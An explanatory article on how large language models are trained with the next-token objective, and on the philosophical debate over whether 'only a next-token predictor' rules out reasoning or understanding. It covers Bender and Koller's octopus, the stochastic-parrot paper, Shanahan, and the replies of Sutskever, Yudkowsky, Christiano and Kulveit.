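# Does a training objective determine what an AI system becomes? The "only a next-token predictor" objection and its critics

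## How a language model is trained and what its objective is

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a piece of text and computes, for every token (a word or word fragment) in a fixed list, the probability that it comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. The first and broadest stage of training, pretraining, adjusts the network until its probabilities fit a very large body of writing. The result is a base model. Later stages, together called post-training, turn the base model into one that answers questions and follows instructions. A training objective is the quantity that training adjusts a network to lower or raise. In pretraining, the objective is next-token prediction.

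### Tokens and probabilities

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most developers build the list of tokens with byte-pair encoding, which finds the most common pair of neighbouring symbols, merges them into a new symbol, and repeats. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives the example of the string "abcababc". The most common pair is "ab", and replacing it with "d" gives "dcddc". The most common pair is then "dc", and replacing it with "e" gives "ede". The string is now three symbols long instead of eight, but the alphabet has grown from three symbols to five. On English text, the same procedure turns most common words into single tokens and leaves rare words in pieces. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and some current models have more than 200,000, according to *Words as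 Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026).

The network converts each token of the input into a list of numbers, passes these through many layers of arithmetic, and ends with one score $z_k$ for each token $k$ in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

After "The cat sat on the", the output might be 0.5 for "mat", 0.3 for "floor" and 0.2 for "sofa", with almost zero for everything else. The output depends on the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside its layers. GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. The network uses the same parameters for every input, whatever its length or subject.

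### The loss

Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction was. The loss for one prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\ell = -\ln q_{\text{actual}}$$

Suppose the text continues with "mat". A model that gave "mat" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), while one that gave it 0.05 has a loss of 3.00. The loss is zero if the model is certain of the right token, and it grows without limit as the probability of that token approaches zero. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8. Pretraining starts at roughly this value because the parameters begin as random numbers. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at every position is the token that comes next.

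The pretraining objective is the average of this loss over the training text. Overconfident predictions increase it. Suppose half of all texts with this opening continue with "mat" and half with "floor". A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. A model that gives "mat" 0.99 and "floor" 0.01 has a loss of 0.01 half the time and 4.61 the other half, so it averages 2.31. No model can average less than 0.69 here, because the two continuations are equally common. Baptista and colleagues derive the general result that the average loss equals a constant that depends only on the text, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the text's distribution and the model's, which is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies of the continuations.

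Lowering the loss also means raising the probability that the model gives to the training text as a whole. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, a method much older than neural networks. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, introduces it with a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20. That count has a probability of about 0.24 if the chance of heads is 0.85, but only about 0.001 if the coin is fair. Maximum likelihood picks 0.85 because that value makes the observed count most probable. Pretraining applies the same criterion to billions of parameters instead of one.

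### Gradient descent

With one parameter it is feasible to try out values. With billions it isn't, and developers use gradient descent. The training program computes the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, that is, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter alone increased slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the downhill direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L$$

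Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ for the average loss and $\alpha$ for the step size. Most developers use a refinement called AdamW, which adapts the step size to each parameter.

For the output score of the token that actually came next, the slope is $q - 1$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave that token. For any other token, the slope is that token's probability. If the next token was "mat", the slope for its score is −0.5 when the model gave it a probability of 0.5 and −0.95 when the model gave it 0.05, so a worse prediction produces a larger adjustment. Each adjustment raises the score of "mat" and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. An algorithm called backpropagation then uses these slopes to calculate the slope for every earlier parameter, working backward layer by layer.

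A single training step changes a model very little. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran one official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. The stage has 23,852 updates, each using 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens, or about 2.1 million predictions. The team added documents that were new to the model and held back a closely matched partner for each. One exposure raised the log-probability of a document's tokens by an average of 0.022 nats more than that of its partner, enough to lift a probability of 0.5 to about 0.51.

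Training steps on one text also affect predictions on others, as expected, since every prediction depends on the same parameters. The new run predicted scientific papers that the team never inserted better than the official run did, by 0.042 nats per token, apparently because its training data now included more papers of the same sort.

### From the next token to whole texts

Predicting one token at a time sounds like a narrow thing to do. In a mathematical sense it is completely general. The chain rule of probability expresses the probability of any sequence as a product of next-token probabilities:

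$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The probability of the text "The cat sat" is the probability that a text starts with "The", times the probability of "cat" after "The", times the probability of "sat" after "The cat". If these are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.2, the text has a probability of 0.0002. The loss on each word is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, so the three losses are 2.30, 4.61 and 1.61. Because logarithms turn a product into a sum, these add up to 8.52, which is minus the logarithm of 0.0002. The total next-token loss on a text is therefore the loss on the text as a whole.

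Chen (2026) notes in *How Generative Models Generate* that this factorisation holds for any joint distribution. So for every distribution over texts, including one that contains only valid proofs or only winning chess games, there is a set of next-token probabilities that reproduces it exactly. This does not establish whether a network of a given size can represent those probabilities, or whether gradient descent on a given body of text would find them.

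The chain rule also explains how a predictor can write. A program runs the model on the text so far, draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats with the longer text. The program stops when it draws a special token that marks the end of a text. With the probabilities above, half of the continuations of "The cat sat on the" would begin with "mat", and about a third with "floor".

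The person running the program can change how it samples tokens. One common setting is the temperature $T$, which divides every score before the softmax. At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At $T = 0.5$ they become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, making the most probable token even more likely, and at $T = 2$ they flatten to 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. The program can also always take the most probable token, though Pietsch remarks that the most human-like texts come from occasionally choosing less probable ones.

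During pretraining, the text before each prediction comes from the training data, regardless of what the model would have predicted. When the model writes, as Chen explains, its own earlier tokens become the text it continues. An unlikely token sampled early on therefore becomes part of the input for everything after it. The model's parameters stay fixed while it writes.

### The later stages

A base model continues the text it is given, which is different from answering a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling law and the 2009 calendar. Given the same prompt, Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training, writes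 two sentences about Bush and his terms of office, then stops.

Post-training usually combines three methods. In instruction tuning, developers continue training the model on requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's responses, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to these comparisons. They then adjust the language model so that its responses get a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from checking the result, for instance whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether code passes its tests. The recipes vary, even within one family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family whose developers published the whole process. They pretrained the models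 on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and added two much shorter stages on selected text. They then made three kinds of model from the same base: one that writes out long reasoning before it answers, one that answers directly, and one that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning. For the first two, they used direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons of better and worse responses without training a separate reward model.

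Pretraining and instruction tuning both use the next-token loss. Baptista and colleagues point out that the optimisation problem in fine-tuning is often identical to the one in pretraining, with a different and much smaller set of texts. Neither form of reinforcement learning has it as the objective. There the aim is a high expected reward $r$ for the whole response $x$, where the responses come from the model itself, and no reference text supplies a correct next token. The machinery is closer than this makes it sound, though. The basic gradient for reinforcement learning is

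$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x) \sum_i \nabla_\theta \ln q(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big]$$

and the sum on the right is the same one that pretraining uses to make a text more probable. The text is now the model's own output, and the reward decides how hard to push. In practice developers subtract a baseline from the reward, so that responses which do worse than the baseline become less probable. After all this the network still produces one distribution over next tokens at a time, but the distribution no longer has the job of matching how human texts continue. How much these stages really change is a matter of dispute.

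### Objective, data, parameters, mechanism and behaviour

The debate over how next-token prediction shapes a system tends to conflate five things that can vary separately. One is the objective, the formula for the loss, which fits on one line and contains nothing about cats, grammar or arithmetic.

What a model learns to produce comes from its training data. The same loss function applied to different text yields a different model, and instruction tuning depends on this. It keeps the loss but trains the model on requests and responses, so a model that used to follow a question with loosely related text starts answering it.

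The objective and the data together do not determine the learned parameters. The Allen Institute released three runs of the OLMo 2 1B stage that Banaei and colleagues studied, each with a different random seed. The two runs the team used for comparison had the same data in a different order and ended with different parameters.

The mechanism is the computation a model performs with its parameters to turn an input into an output. Researchers need to experiment on the inside of the network to find out whether the probability of 0.5 for "mat" comes from a stored copy of a nursery phrase or from something more general about what cats sit on. Reading the parameters isn't enough, even for an open model, whose parameters anyone can download.

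A model's behaviour in use depends on more than the network. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples drawn from it, and the training objective from the product a company builds around the model. Changing the temperature alone changes the samples, as does changing the text that the product places before the user's question. Lin cites a test on the factual benchmark FreshQA in which adding retrieved documents to the input improved GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6 to 49.0 per cent without changing its parameters.

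## What the claim "only a next-token predictor" says

People who call a language model "only a next-token predictor" usually mean that it cannot reason or understand. Tyler Austin Harper brought the argument to a wide audience in *The Atlantic* in June 2025. He argued that language models understand nothing and produce text without thinking, by estimating from statistics which word is likely to come next. The academic papers behind the phrase are older and make different arguments. Two are about meaning and one is about belief. The closest they come to Harper's argument is a sentence whose wording its author now regrets.

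### Form and meaning

The argument about meaning began as a complaint about how researchers wrote. When Google released the language model BERT in 2018, its developers described training "a model that understands sentence relationships". *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) collected such phrases and called them gross overclaims if words like "understands" were meant in their human sense. The paper's thesis was that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, even in principle.

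The thesis depends on two definitions. Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between expressions $e$ and communicative intents $i$, the things a speaker wants to get across or bring about by using them:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Understanding an expression means getting from $e$ to $i$. A second relation, $C$, pairs each expression with its standing meaning, the part that stays constant across contexts. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon for the camera", the listener starts from the standing meaning and uses the situation to work out that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside the coat. Both relations connect language to something outside it. A body of text contains the expressions but not what they are paired with, so Bender and Koller conclude that it holds too little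 information for a system to learn either relation.

They illustrate this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An extremely intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. O handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, O gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that when A talked about ropes and nails. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. O cannot help her because it has no idea what a stick is.

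Bender and Koller use the story to argue that O never learned what the words mean and that its ignorance would eventually show. They likewise predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they put the bear question to GPT-2, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" That reply is weak evidence about later models. O had listened to two people chatting, whereas plenty of written advice exists on bears and on sticks, and a model trained on enough of it might give A a useful answer. A useful answer would count against the claim that ignorance must show, but not against the claim about meaning, because Bender and Koller define meaning as a link to something outside the text.

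They also describe a simpler case. They define the meaning of a Java program as the function it computes from inputs to outputs. A language model is then trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, so it never sees the result of running a program.

### The parrot

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which is mostly about how big language models should be. It discusses the environmental impact and financial cost of training, datasets too large for anyone to document, and how internet text overrepresents dominant viewpoints. One passage defines a language model as a system that "haphazardly" stitches together linguistic forms from its training data, using probabilistic information about how they combine but "without any reference to meaning".

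Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, revisited the phrase "stochastic parrot" in an October 2024 interview, published as Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025), *Unsafe AI for Education*. She prefers to trace it to the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, because real parrots undoubtedly have some kind of inner life. "Stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution, so a stochastic parrot does not repeat its data word for word, and a model that writes a new sentence is not a counterexample. Bender says the phrase describes language models and does not insult them, because they have no inner life. She finds it dehumanising when applied to people, as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did when he tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u".

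The description relies on an argument about meaning from the 2020 paper, and Bender still holds to it. She told El País, in *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), that language models only manipulate form and that readers supply the meaning by reflex. Her position has also become harder to test. A sufficiently good performance would at least have counted against the 2020 argument, but it is hard to see what performance could count against her later claims. Bender and Inie write in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026) that even flawless execution of a task people associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent, and in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) Bender calls intelligence itself an ill-defined concept.

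Part of the 2021 passage is testable. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through it sentence by sentence, starting with the claim that a model generates text without any wish to tell anyone anything, any "model of the world" or any idea of what the reader is thinking. Whether a network contains a model of the world is a question about its mechanism, and researchers have looked inside networks for one. Salvaggio prefers a narrower reading. He suggests that a network might contain a model of a closed world built out of text, and that its output could still fail to refer to the state of our world. He has the most trouble with the claim about the reader's state of mind, because companies use human feedback to fit their models' text to an imagined reader. His own version of the parrot is a system that produces fluent text with no informed intention and no accountability, though looking inside a network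 would not settle whether the system is accountable.

People also use language models differently now. Bender recalls in the interview that in late 2020, most people used them as components. A transcription program would propose several possible sentences, and the language model would rank them by how much they resembled ordinary text. The information came from the speaker. She and her co-authors felt that their worry about models that generate text on their own was hard to defend. Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", published a post in March 2026 titled *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*. She applies the phrase to language models but not to the larger AI systems that companies now build around them.

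### Prediction and belief

The wording closest to the popular objection comes from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he wrote that a bare language model does not "really" know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence ...".

Shanahan gives a model three openings: "The first person to walk on the Moon was", "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" and "Twinkle twinkle". It continues with "Neil Armstrong", "the Shire" and "little star". To a reader, these are a fact about the world, a fact about a novel and some words from a nursery rhyme. In each case, the model is predicting which words are likely to come next in text of this kind. Shanahan therefore argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.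 The nursery rhyme shows the difference, because someone can know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" even though "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact.

This is a good argument that knowing word order is different from knowing geography. It does not show that a system which completes the sentence correctly knows only word order, since a geographer would complete it the same way.

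Shanahan anticipated the reply that neural networks can approximate any computable function, so training may discover internal mechanisms that deserve names like "knowledge" and "belief". He accepts that a model can encode knowledge, in the way an encyclopedia does. But he says that, whatever its mechanisms, the bare model has no access to an external reality against which to check its words, and no other language users to agree or disagree with. Most of his case rests on this lack of contact with the world, and much less of it on the famous remark that the model only predicts sequences.

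Two years later, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) objected to how people had used it. He denies that he ever meant a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. He is interested in when the word "belief" fits. He thinks its original use is in situations like one person asking whether a pot is full of water and another walking over to look. A network that only returns probabilities is far from that, and a chatbot is a little closer because it at least does something. Image input, web access, the ability to run code and finally a robot body each bring a system closer and reduce the need for caution about the word. He would also now write that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, instead of "can be reduced to" it. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), which he co-wrote, finds little reason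 to take a model's statements about its own consciousness seriously, but holds that contemporary models are "surely more than" stochastic parrots.

### Four things the claim can mean

"It is a next-token predictor" can be a statement about any of four things:

- The system outputs one token at a time.
- Its developers trained it to predict tokens.
- Its mechanism consists of word statistics and nothing else.
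- Its aim is to predict tokens.

The system does output one token at a time, if "the system" includes the program that samples from the network's probabilities. It doesn't follow that the system thinks only one token ahead, or that it doesn't think at all.

To test that inference, suppose a mathematician dictates to a typist, one word at a time, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. After "Take any finite list of primes, multiply them all together and add", her next word is "one". She may say it because she sees that the new number will leave a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so none of them divides it. She may have memorized the proof at school and forgotten why it works. Or she may be sounding out words from a card in a language she does not speak. The typist ends up with the same page in each case, so the format of the output excludes none of these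 mechanisms, as the generality of the chain rule already suggested.

Producing text one word at a time does impose limits. Neither the mathematician nor the model can take back a word once it is out. The mathematician can stop and think for an hour before the next word, while the model does a limited amount of arithmetic per token and has to write out intermediate steps if it needs more. These limits affect which problems a system can solve, but they aren't evidence that it solves them by using word frequencies.

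Bender does not rely on word-by-word output either. She distinguishes people from language models by what their words connect to. One of her interviewers, Robert Farrow, told a philosophy professor that language models produce one token after another, and the professor joked that he thought the same way. Bender answered that people experience form and meaning together, whereas a language model has only form.

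The claim that developers trained the system to predict tokens describes its history. It is true of a base model but incomplete for a chatbot that has also been through reinforcement learning. Shanahan says in a footnote to his 2022 paper that his description of what a model does still holds after such fine-tuning. He is right that the output is still a set of probabilities for the next token. It is less clear that those probabilities still estimate how human text would continue, since later training moves them away from that.

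The statement about word statistics is harder to assess because it has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, the model stores how often words follow one another and looks up the next word. A complete table would need a row for every possible context. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 127 trillion possible contexts of just three tokens, and GPT-3 has only 175 billion parameters. The table could leave out contexts that never occur in the training text, but then it would have no row for a new one, and almost any text is new after a few sentences. So the network has to generalise to contexts that are not in its training data. This argument doesn't show how it generalises, and the method might still be crude.

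In the weak version, "word statistics" means only that the model's probabilities fit the statistics of text. That is true of every good predictor, including one that reasons. If most of the multiplications in a body of text are correct, a procedure that actually multiplies 17 by 23 will fit that text's statistics very well. The weak version is therefore easy to defend, but it doesn't rule out reasoning or anything else a good predictor might do. The strong version would rule out a good deal, but only evidence about the model's mechanism could establish it.

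The last statement, that the system aims to predict, attributes a purpose to it. During pretraining, the text supplies the correct next token at every position. When a chatbot writes a reply, that reply doesn't exist yet, so there is no correct next token for the model to match, and in ordinary use no program computes a loss. "Predicting" here means running a computation that training shaped, and a system could do that while having some other aim, or none.

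### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the popular argument looks like this:

1. Developers trained the system only to predict tokens.
2. A system that developers trained only to do X does only X.
3. Predicting tokens is neither reasoning nor understanding.

Therefore the system neither reasons nor understands.

The argument uses "predict" in two senses. In the premise about training, to predict is to give a high probability to the token that actually came next. This is a task, and the loss measures success at it regardless of the method. In the premise that prediction is neither reasoning nor understanding, the word has to mean a method, something like picking words by how often they follow other words. It is obvious that reasoning is absent only if "predict" has this second meaning.

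A school might mark its pupils' arithmetic only on the final answer. In one sense, it trains them only to write down the right number, which is not the same as doing arithmetic. But it would be odd to conclude that the pupils do no arithmetic, especially if they kept getting new problems right. Some may be copying from a neighbour, though, and a teacher could not tell which from the marks alone.

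The table runs the argument with each meaning held fixed.

| If "predict tokens" means... | Did developers train only for this? | Does the system do only this? | Would this exclude reasoning? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| giving probabilities for the next token | The network's design already guarantees it | Yes | No |
| matching how texts actually continue | Yes, for a base model | Yes, for a base model seen from outside | No |
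| reading off how often words follow one another | No, the loss ignores the method | Unknown without evidence about the mechanism | Yes |
| aiming at a correct forecast | No, the loss ignores aims | Unknown without evidence about the system | No, a forecaster may need to reason |

The argument needs a yes in every column of some row, and no row has one.

The premise that a system trained only to do X does only X also has problems. Critics often test it on humans, whom evolution selected for reproduction. Bender and Koller's own survey contains a less contentious counterexample. Language models learned English subject–verb agreement, and researchers found information resembling linguists' syntax trees in BERT's internal word representations, though nobody had trained the models to represent grammar. A defender can reply that representing grammar is part of predicting text well. That seems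 right, but reasoning might be part of it too, so the premise no longer rules reasoning out.

One could repair the argument by weakening its conclusion. The octopus's small talk suggests that a system can predict some text without understanding any of it, so it is true that a given model may not understand. Or one could add the premise that this particular model works by word frequency. The conclusion about reasoning would then follow, but it would depend on that claim about the inside of the network, and the premises about training would be unnecessary.

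### Why the parrot is a separate claim

Calling a system a "stochastic parrot" and calling it a "next-token predictor" are logically independent claims, though people use the terms almost as synonyms in conversation. The parrot claim is about whether the system's words connect to anything outside language, while the predictor claim is about its output, training, mechanism or aim.

Bender and Koller's argument depends on what the training data contain, not on whether the model predicts the next token. They define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings, in any order. BERT, one of their main examples, learned by filling in blanks in the middle of sentences. Their conclusion would be the same if BERT had learned from the same text by predicting the next token. But if the data paired the Java programs with the results of running them, or sentences with photographs, the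 data would contain more than form. Their argument would then no longer apply, even to a next-token predictor, so predicting the next token does not by itself make a model a parrot.

A system that produces language without reference to meaning, and so counts as a parrot, need not be a statistical predictor either. ELIZA, the 1966 chatbot that Bender and Koller mention, followed hand-written rules and had no training. In John Searle's Chinese Room, which they also discuss, a man who understands no Chinese answers questions in the language by following a rulebook.

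The parrot claim also doesn't show by itself that a system can't reason. A proof-checking program has no access to what "prime" or "line" refers to, but it can still separate valid proofs from invalid ones. If that counts as reasoning, or even as one ingredient of it, then a system could reason while lacking meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. Someone who thinks that real reasoning requires a grasp of what the symbols stand for won't count it, but that requirement is an additional premise, and neither the octopus thought experiment nor the training objective provides it.

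### What remains of the objection

The objection doesn't prove that language models cannot reason or understand, but it is a good warning against treating their answers as evidence of understanding in the way we would treat a person's. If a stranger gives good answers in Finnish, we naturally conclude that she understands Finnish, because people who don't understand it can almost never do this. A language model's training pushes it toward producing good answers in Finnish whether or not it develops any understanding.

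Bayes' rule makes the difference explicit. Let $U$ be the hypothesis that the speaker understands and $E$ the apt answer:

$$\frac{P(U \mid E)}{P(\neg U \mid E)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\neg U)} \times \frac{P(E \mid U)}{P(E \mid \neg U)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a speaker who understands gives an apt answer in Finnish with probability 0.9, and a person who doesn't understand does so with probability 0.01. If the probability of understanding starts at 0.5, one apt answer raises it to about 0.99. But suppose a model trained on a lot of Finnish would give an apt answer with probability 0.6 even if it understood nothing. The same answer then raises the probability that the model understands only from 0.5 to 0.6.

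Bender and Koller cite a real case of this. BERT scored surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension, but mostly by relying on cue words that tended to appear with the right answers. When other researchers added copies of the questions with one part negated, so that the cue words no longer favoured either answer, BERT's score fell to chance.

The warning also limits what the objection can claim, because fluent text is not evidence against understanding, even if it is only weak evidence for it. The evidence is weak because of the test, and a better test can make it stronger. If the cue words in a question point to the wrong answer, a system that merely follows them might succeed with probability 0.1 instead of 0.6, and a correct answer would then raise the probability of understanding from 0.5 to 0.9.

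Shanahan's point about contact with the world also holds, at least for a bare model trained only on text. Better prediction does not let such a model check its statements against the world. It is less clear how far the point extends to systems with tools. Shanahan counts web access as a step toward the ordinary use of "belief". Salvaggio is not persuaded. He grants that a model can confirm that a train has left by consulting a live timetable, but argues that the model is still only receiving text and responding with text. Most passengers also learn of a departure by reading about it, but a passenger who distrusts the departures board can walk to the platform and check.

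## What accurate prediction of text requires

Predicting that "little" comes after "Twinkle, twinkle" takes no reasoning, but predicting the last line of a calculation is harder. Many critics of the "only a next-token predictor" objection argue that a system can't predict human writing well in general unless it models whatever produced the writing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". Part of this claim follows from the mathematics of the loss, but the part about what real networks learn needs separate evidence.

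### What a missed regularity costs

Let $p(x)$ be the true probability of each next token $x$ in some context, and $q(x)$ the model's probability. Writing $\ln q$ as $\ln p - \ln (p/q)$ splits the expected loss into two sums:

$$-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x) + \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The first sum is the entropy of the text, its inherent unpredictability, which no model can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Of the overconfident model's 2.31-nat loss on "mat" and "floor", 0.69 nats were entropy and about 1.6 were divergence.

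A regularity here is anything about the earlier text that changes the probabilities of what follows. A model that misses one assigns the wrong probabilities in those contexts, which increases its divergence from the true distribution. Suppose one author always writes "colour", another always writes "color", and both are equally common. A predictor that ignores the author can do no better than give each spelling a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 0.69 nats each time the word appears. A predictor that infers the author from earlier text, perhaps from a "favourite" in the first paragraph, has no loss on the spelling. If the earlier text makes one author only 90 per cent likely, the lowest possible average loss is 0.33 nats.

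In general, the best predictor that ignores a feature $A$ of the context $C$ has an extra average loss of

$$H(X \mid C) - H(X \mid C, A) = I(X; A \mid C)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the next token $X$ given what the predictor uses, and $I$, the mutual information, is how much knowing $A$ reduces that entropy. If $A$ is whether the author is left-handed, and this never affects what she writes, then ignoring it is free.

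The formula measures how much a piece of information improves prediction, not how a model has to store it. A predictor could keep track of whether the author is British, or it could copy whichever spelling of "colour" came earlier. From the second occurrence on, both methods predict the spelling of that word equally well. But British authors also write "centre" and "lorry" and put the day before the month, and one variable for nationality can replace a long list of separate rules. A model of the author is therefore an efficient way to store this information, though not the only one.

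The formula also applies to text in general, whereas a network could get a low loss on its training text by memorizing it. On new text, developers can measure the total loss but not how much of it is entropy and how much is divergence, because nobody knows the entropy of human writing. A loss of 2 nats could be 1.9 nats of entropy and 0.1 of divergence, which would leave little to learn, or 1 nat of each, which would leave much more.

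### The detective and the physics professor

Sutskever's best-known example comes from a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. In Alan D. Thompson's edited transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he describes a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to name the criminal, and the task is to predict the next word, which is the name. Sutskever argued that a network's understanding of the text increases as it gets better at predicting such words. He also said in the same talk that a network trained this way learns "some representation of the process that produced the text", according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023).

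If a mystery novel has ten suspects and a predictor considers them equally likely, it gives the right name a probability of 0.1 and has a loss of 2.30 nats. A predictor that has worked out who did it has a loss near zero. Mystery writers rarely choose the most obvious suspect or someone who appears on only one page. If habits like these are enough to give the murderer a probability of 0.3, the loss falls to 1.20. That is nearly half of the possible reduction, and it requires no use of the clues. If the novel is famous, the network may also have been trained on a plot summary. A somewhat better prediction of the name is therefore weak evidence that the network reasoned from the clues, but near-certainty about the culprit in many new, well-constructed mysteries would be strong evidence.

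Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give an example that leaves a predictor fewer shortcuts in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A student asks a physics professor a question, she thinks in silence, and the transcript continues with her answer. To predict the answer, a system has to predict how she will understand the question, what she knows and how she will apply it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI that can predict a novel answer the first time it appears must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

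This seems right if the AI can do it reliably for many new questions, since lucky guesses and stock phrases would not be enough. It need not think the same thoughts as the professor, but it has to reach her answers somehow. The conclusion depends on the AI succeeding, though, and penalising it in training for failing to predict the professor doesn't guarantee that it will.

Sutskever also told Huang that networks that had never received an image could tell that red is more similar to orange than to blue. He estimated that a person hears about a billion words in a lifetime, so people need their eyes to learn such things. A network that reads trillions of words, he said, can learn some of them from text alone. Bender and Koller could reply that the network has learned how colour words relate to each other but still lacks the link from "red" to red things. Still, the similarities between colours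 are facts about human vision, and they affect text in ways that a good predictor can use.

### Predictors and imitators

Yudkowsky's central point in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) is that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. He uses this point to attack the claim some people make that a model trained on human writing can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it.

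Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8051, 83, 97". Whoever made the list chose 83 and 97 and multiplied them, but a predictor reads 8051 first and has to factor it. If the primes have hundreds of digits, a computer can still multiply them quickly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. The product determines the factors, so their entropy given the product is zero, and all the predictor's loss on them comes from the divergence between its probabilities and the true ones.

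Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. A scientist can write the results section of a paper after seeing the results, while a predictor has to work out how the experiment went. A poet may spend an hour on a few lines that a network has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. A perfect predictor would also anticipate the particular mistakes people make. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who knows a man well enough to play him and reproduce his errors, which doesn't mean that she is as error-prone as he is.

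Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that the task of models like GPT-4 is "harder than being an actual human", and that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking the way humans do.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, agreed that nothing caps the task at human level, but he doubted that the task's difficulty means much for a system nowhere near a perfect score. In a version of rock paper scissors where you see your opponent's move in advance but in encrypted form, perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games is unimpressive, because random moves would do as well. Christiano thought that GPT-4's actual loss was probably much easier to reach than human-level performance on human tasks.

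He also asked whether a model reasons about the world in order to predict what a person would write, or does its best reasoning by predicting what a person would write while reasoning. The loss function doesn't settle this. One could test it by asking a model to predict how a news story will turn out, then asking it to predict what a person would write while thinking the story through step by step. If the second approach gives a better forecast, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps that people take.

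Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, rejected the comparison between the two tasks. He argued that human brains also predict, among other things, their own sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. The comparison makes sense only if it specifies how well each task must be done. He added that facing a hard task doesn't make anyone more capable. For example, being offered a million dollars to prove a famous open conjecture in the next five minutes doesn't make you a better mathematician.

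Kulveit argues that a system with limited resources can often predict a person's systematic errors most efficiently by running something like the process that causes them, which would make the system's thinking more human in that respect. Random errors take too many resources to predict, so such a system would do better to ignore them.

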